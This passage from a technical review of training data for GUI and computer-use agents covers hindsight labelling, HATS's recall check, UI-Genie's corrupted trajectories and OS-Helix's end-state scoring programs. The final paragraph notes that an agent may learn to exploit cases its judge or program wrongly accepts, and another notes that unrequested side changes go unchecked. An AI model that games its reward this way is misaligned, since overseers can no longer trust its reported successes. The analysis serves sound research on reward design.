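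Recall does not catch labels that describe more than the explorer did. If the original recording has three actions and ends at the cart, but the label is "Buy the blue mug", an agent given that label repeats all three actions and then places the order. Recall is 100%, so the false label passes, while precision is only 75%. Recall can also miss an important omission. If the explorer did place the order, but the label is "Add the blue mug to my cart", the new attempt repeats only three of the four recorded actions. Its recall of 75% is above HATS's threshold of 70%, even though the missing action is the purchase. Requiring both high recall and high precision would catch more of these cases.

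HATS concentrates its checking on confusing interface elements, which is sensible because systematic mistakes are likely to cluster there. Like Davinci-Tool, it has to return to the same starting point, which is rarely possible on a live website once the agent has changed something.

### Corrupted trajectories as failures

*UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the lack of failures by creating examples of failure. Its reward model for phone agents, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, predicts whether a proposed action is right, given the instruction, up to five recent screenshots and a text summary of earlier steps. Declaring the task finished counts as an action, so the same model can judge single steps and whole tasks.

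The training set has 517,000 examples, about 55% of them negative. Many of the negatives are actions from an early agent that differ from the recorded correct action, and others are mistakes that an early version of the reward model accepted. For whole tasks, Xiao and colleagues corrupt successful trajectories in three ways:

- **They cut the trajectory short.** A purchase that stops at the cart becomes a failure to buy.
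- **They replace part of it with actions from another task in the same app.** The agent might open the returns page halfway through a purchase.
- **They add unnecessary steps after the task is finished.** The agent buys the mug and then keeps browsing.

Cutting a trajectory short gives the reward model a near miss, which swapped instructions can't provide, but the method depends on the original having succeeded. If a labelling model has called a recording that ends at the cart "Buy the blue mug", cutting it short produces a failure that ends on the mug's page. Training on both teaches the reward model that the cart is the correct place to stop, more firmly than the mislabelled recording would alone. Xiao and colleagues mostly avoid this by starting from human-annotated datasets, which developers who use relabelled data don't have.

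A shortened trajectory can also still be a success. If the agent bought the mug in six steps and then took two unnecessary ones, removing the last step still leaves a completed purchase. To prevent this, developers would first have to cut each recording at the point where the agent reached the goal, as HSL does. The second kind of corruption can produce sequences of screens that never occur in the app, so the reward model may learn to spot the join instead of the mistake. None of the three kinds of corruption deliberately breaks a budget or date requirement.

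UI-Genie's later training data comes from the agent's own attempts. The reward model labels which attempts succeeded, then trains on every step of those attempts as correct. If it mislabels a failed attempt as successful, it learns to treat that attempt's mistakes as correct steps, so systematic errors can grow over the three rounds of training.

For failed attempts, Xiao and colleagues sample five continuations from each step and count the step as correct if any of them completes the task. This helps avoid blaming early steps for a later mistake, but it is noisy on hard tasks. If a continuation from a correct step succeeds 20% of the time, all five fail about a third of the time, and the step is mislabelled as wrong.

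Yuan and colleagues collect real failures by restoring the same state and letting the agent try different actions. Programs check how each attempt ends, and an action that led to success is paired, as the preferred one, with an action that led to failure. Both actions belong to the same instruction, so DPO's usual reasoning applies to these pairs, but not to AgentHER's. Training on only 1,150 pairs raised the τ²-bench score from 85.1 to 88.2. The team generated the environments together with the tasks and checking programs, so these pairs don't provide failures for hindsight labels on ordinary sites.

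### Programs that check the end state

The most complete fix for labelling mistakes is to write a program for each task after exploring, then use it to score any attempt. *OS-Helix*, from October 2026, does this for desktop software. The exploring agent writes the instruction and a list of success conditions, and a second agent turns the conditions into the scoring program. The program has to run without errors and give the starting state a score of zero, so an agent can't succeed by doing nothing.

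Such a program provides examples of failure as well as success, and it can enforce a budget if the budget is one of its conditions. It also makes reinforcement learning practical. After supervised fine-tuning, the 27-billion-parameter agent completed 62.75% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified. Further training, with the programs' scores as the only measure of success, raised this to 66.44%, or about 13 more of the 361 tasks. The checks also helped reduce the supervised data from about 83,000 samples to 31,000 after all filtering.

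The programs still depend on models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both explores and writes the check, so it can misunderstand an instruction the same way in both roles, although a different model (GPT-5.5) reviews the results. The program won't include a condition that the exploring agent leaves out. If the conditions for "Buy the blue mug" require only that an order exists, buying two mugs passes. Unrequested changes elsewhere on the computer also pass unless a condition covers them.

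Programs can also be too strict. The paper reports that checks often depend on a particular version of an application or export format, and that a nearly correct file can score zero because of a minor attribute. These errors are systematic. The same valid way of saving a file fails every time, so reinforcement learning would teach the agent to avoid it. Some tasks may also be impossible because the pipeline can't reliably establish the correct final state in advance.

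The team leaves model-judged checks out of the reinforcement learning reward because these checks are too unreliable. This excludes tasks whose success is visible only on the screen. An agent trained on any of these rewards may also learn to seek out cases that the judge or program wrongly accepts, a problem that *OS-Helix* leaves to future work.
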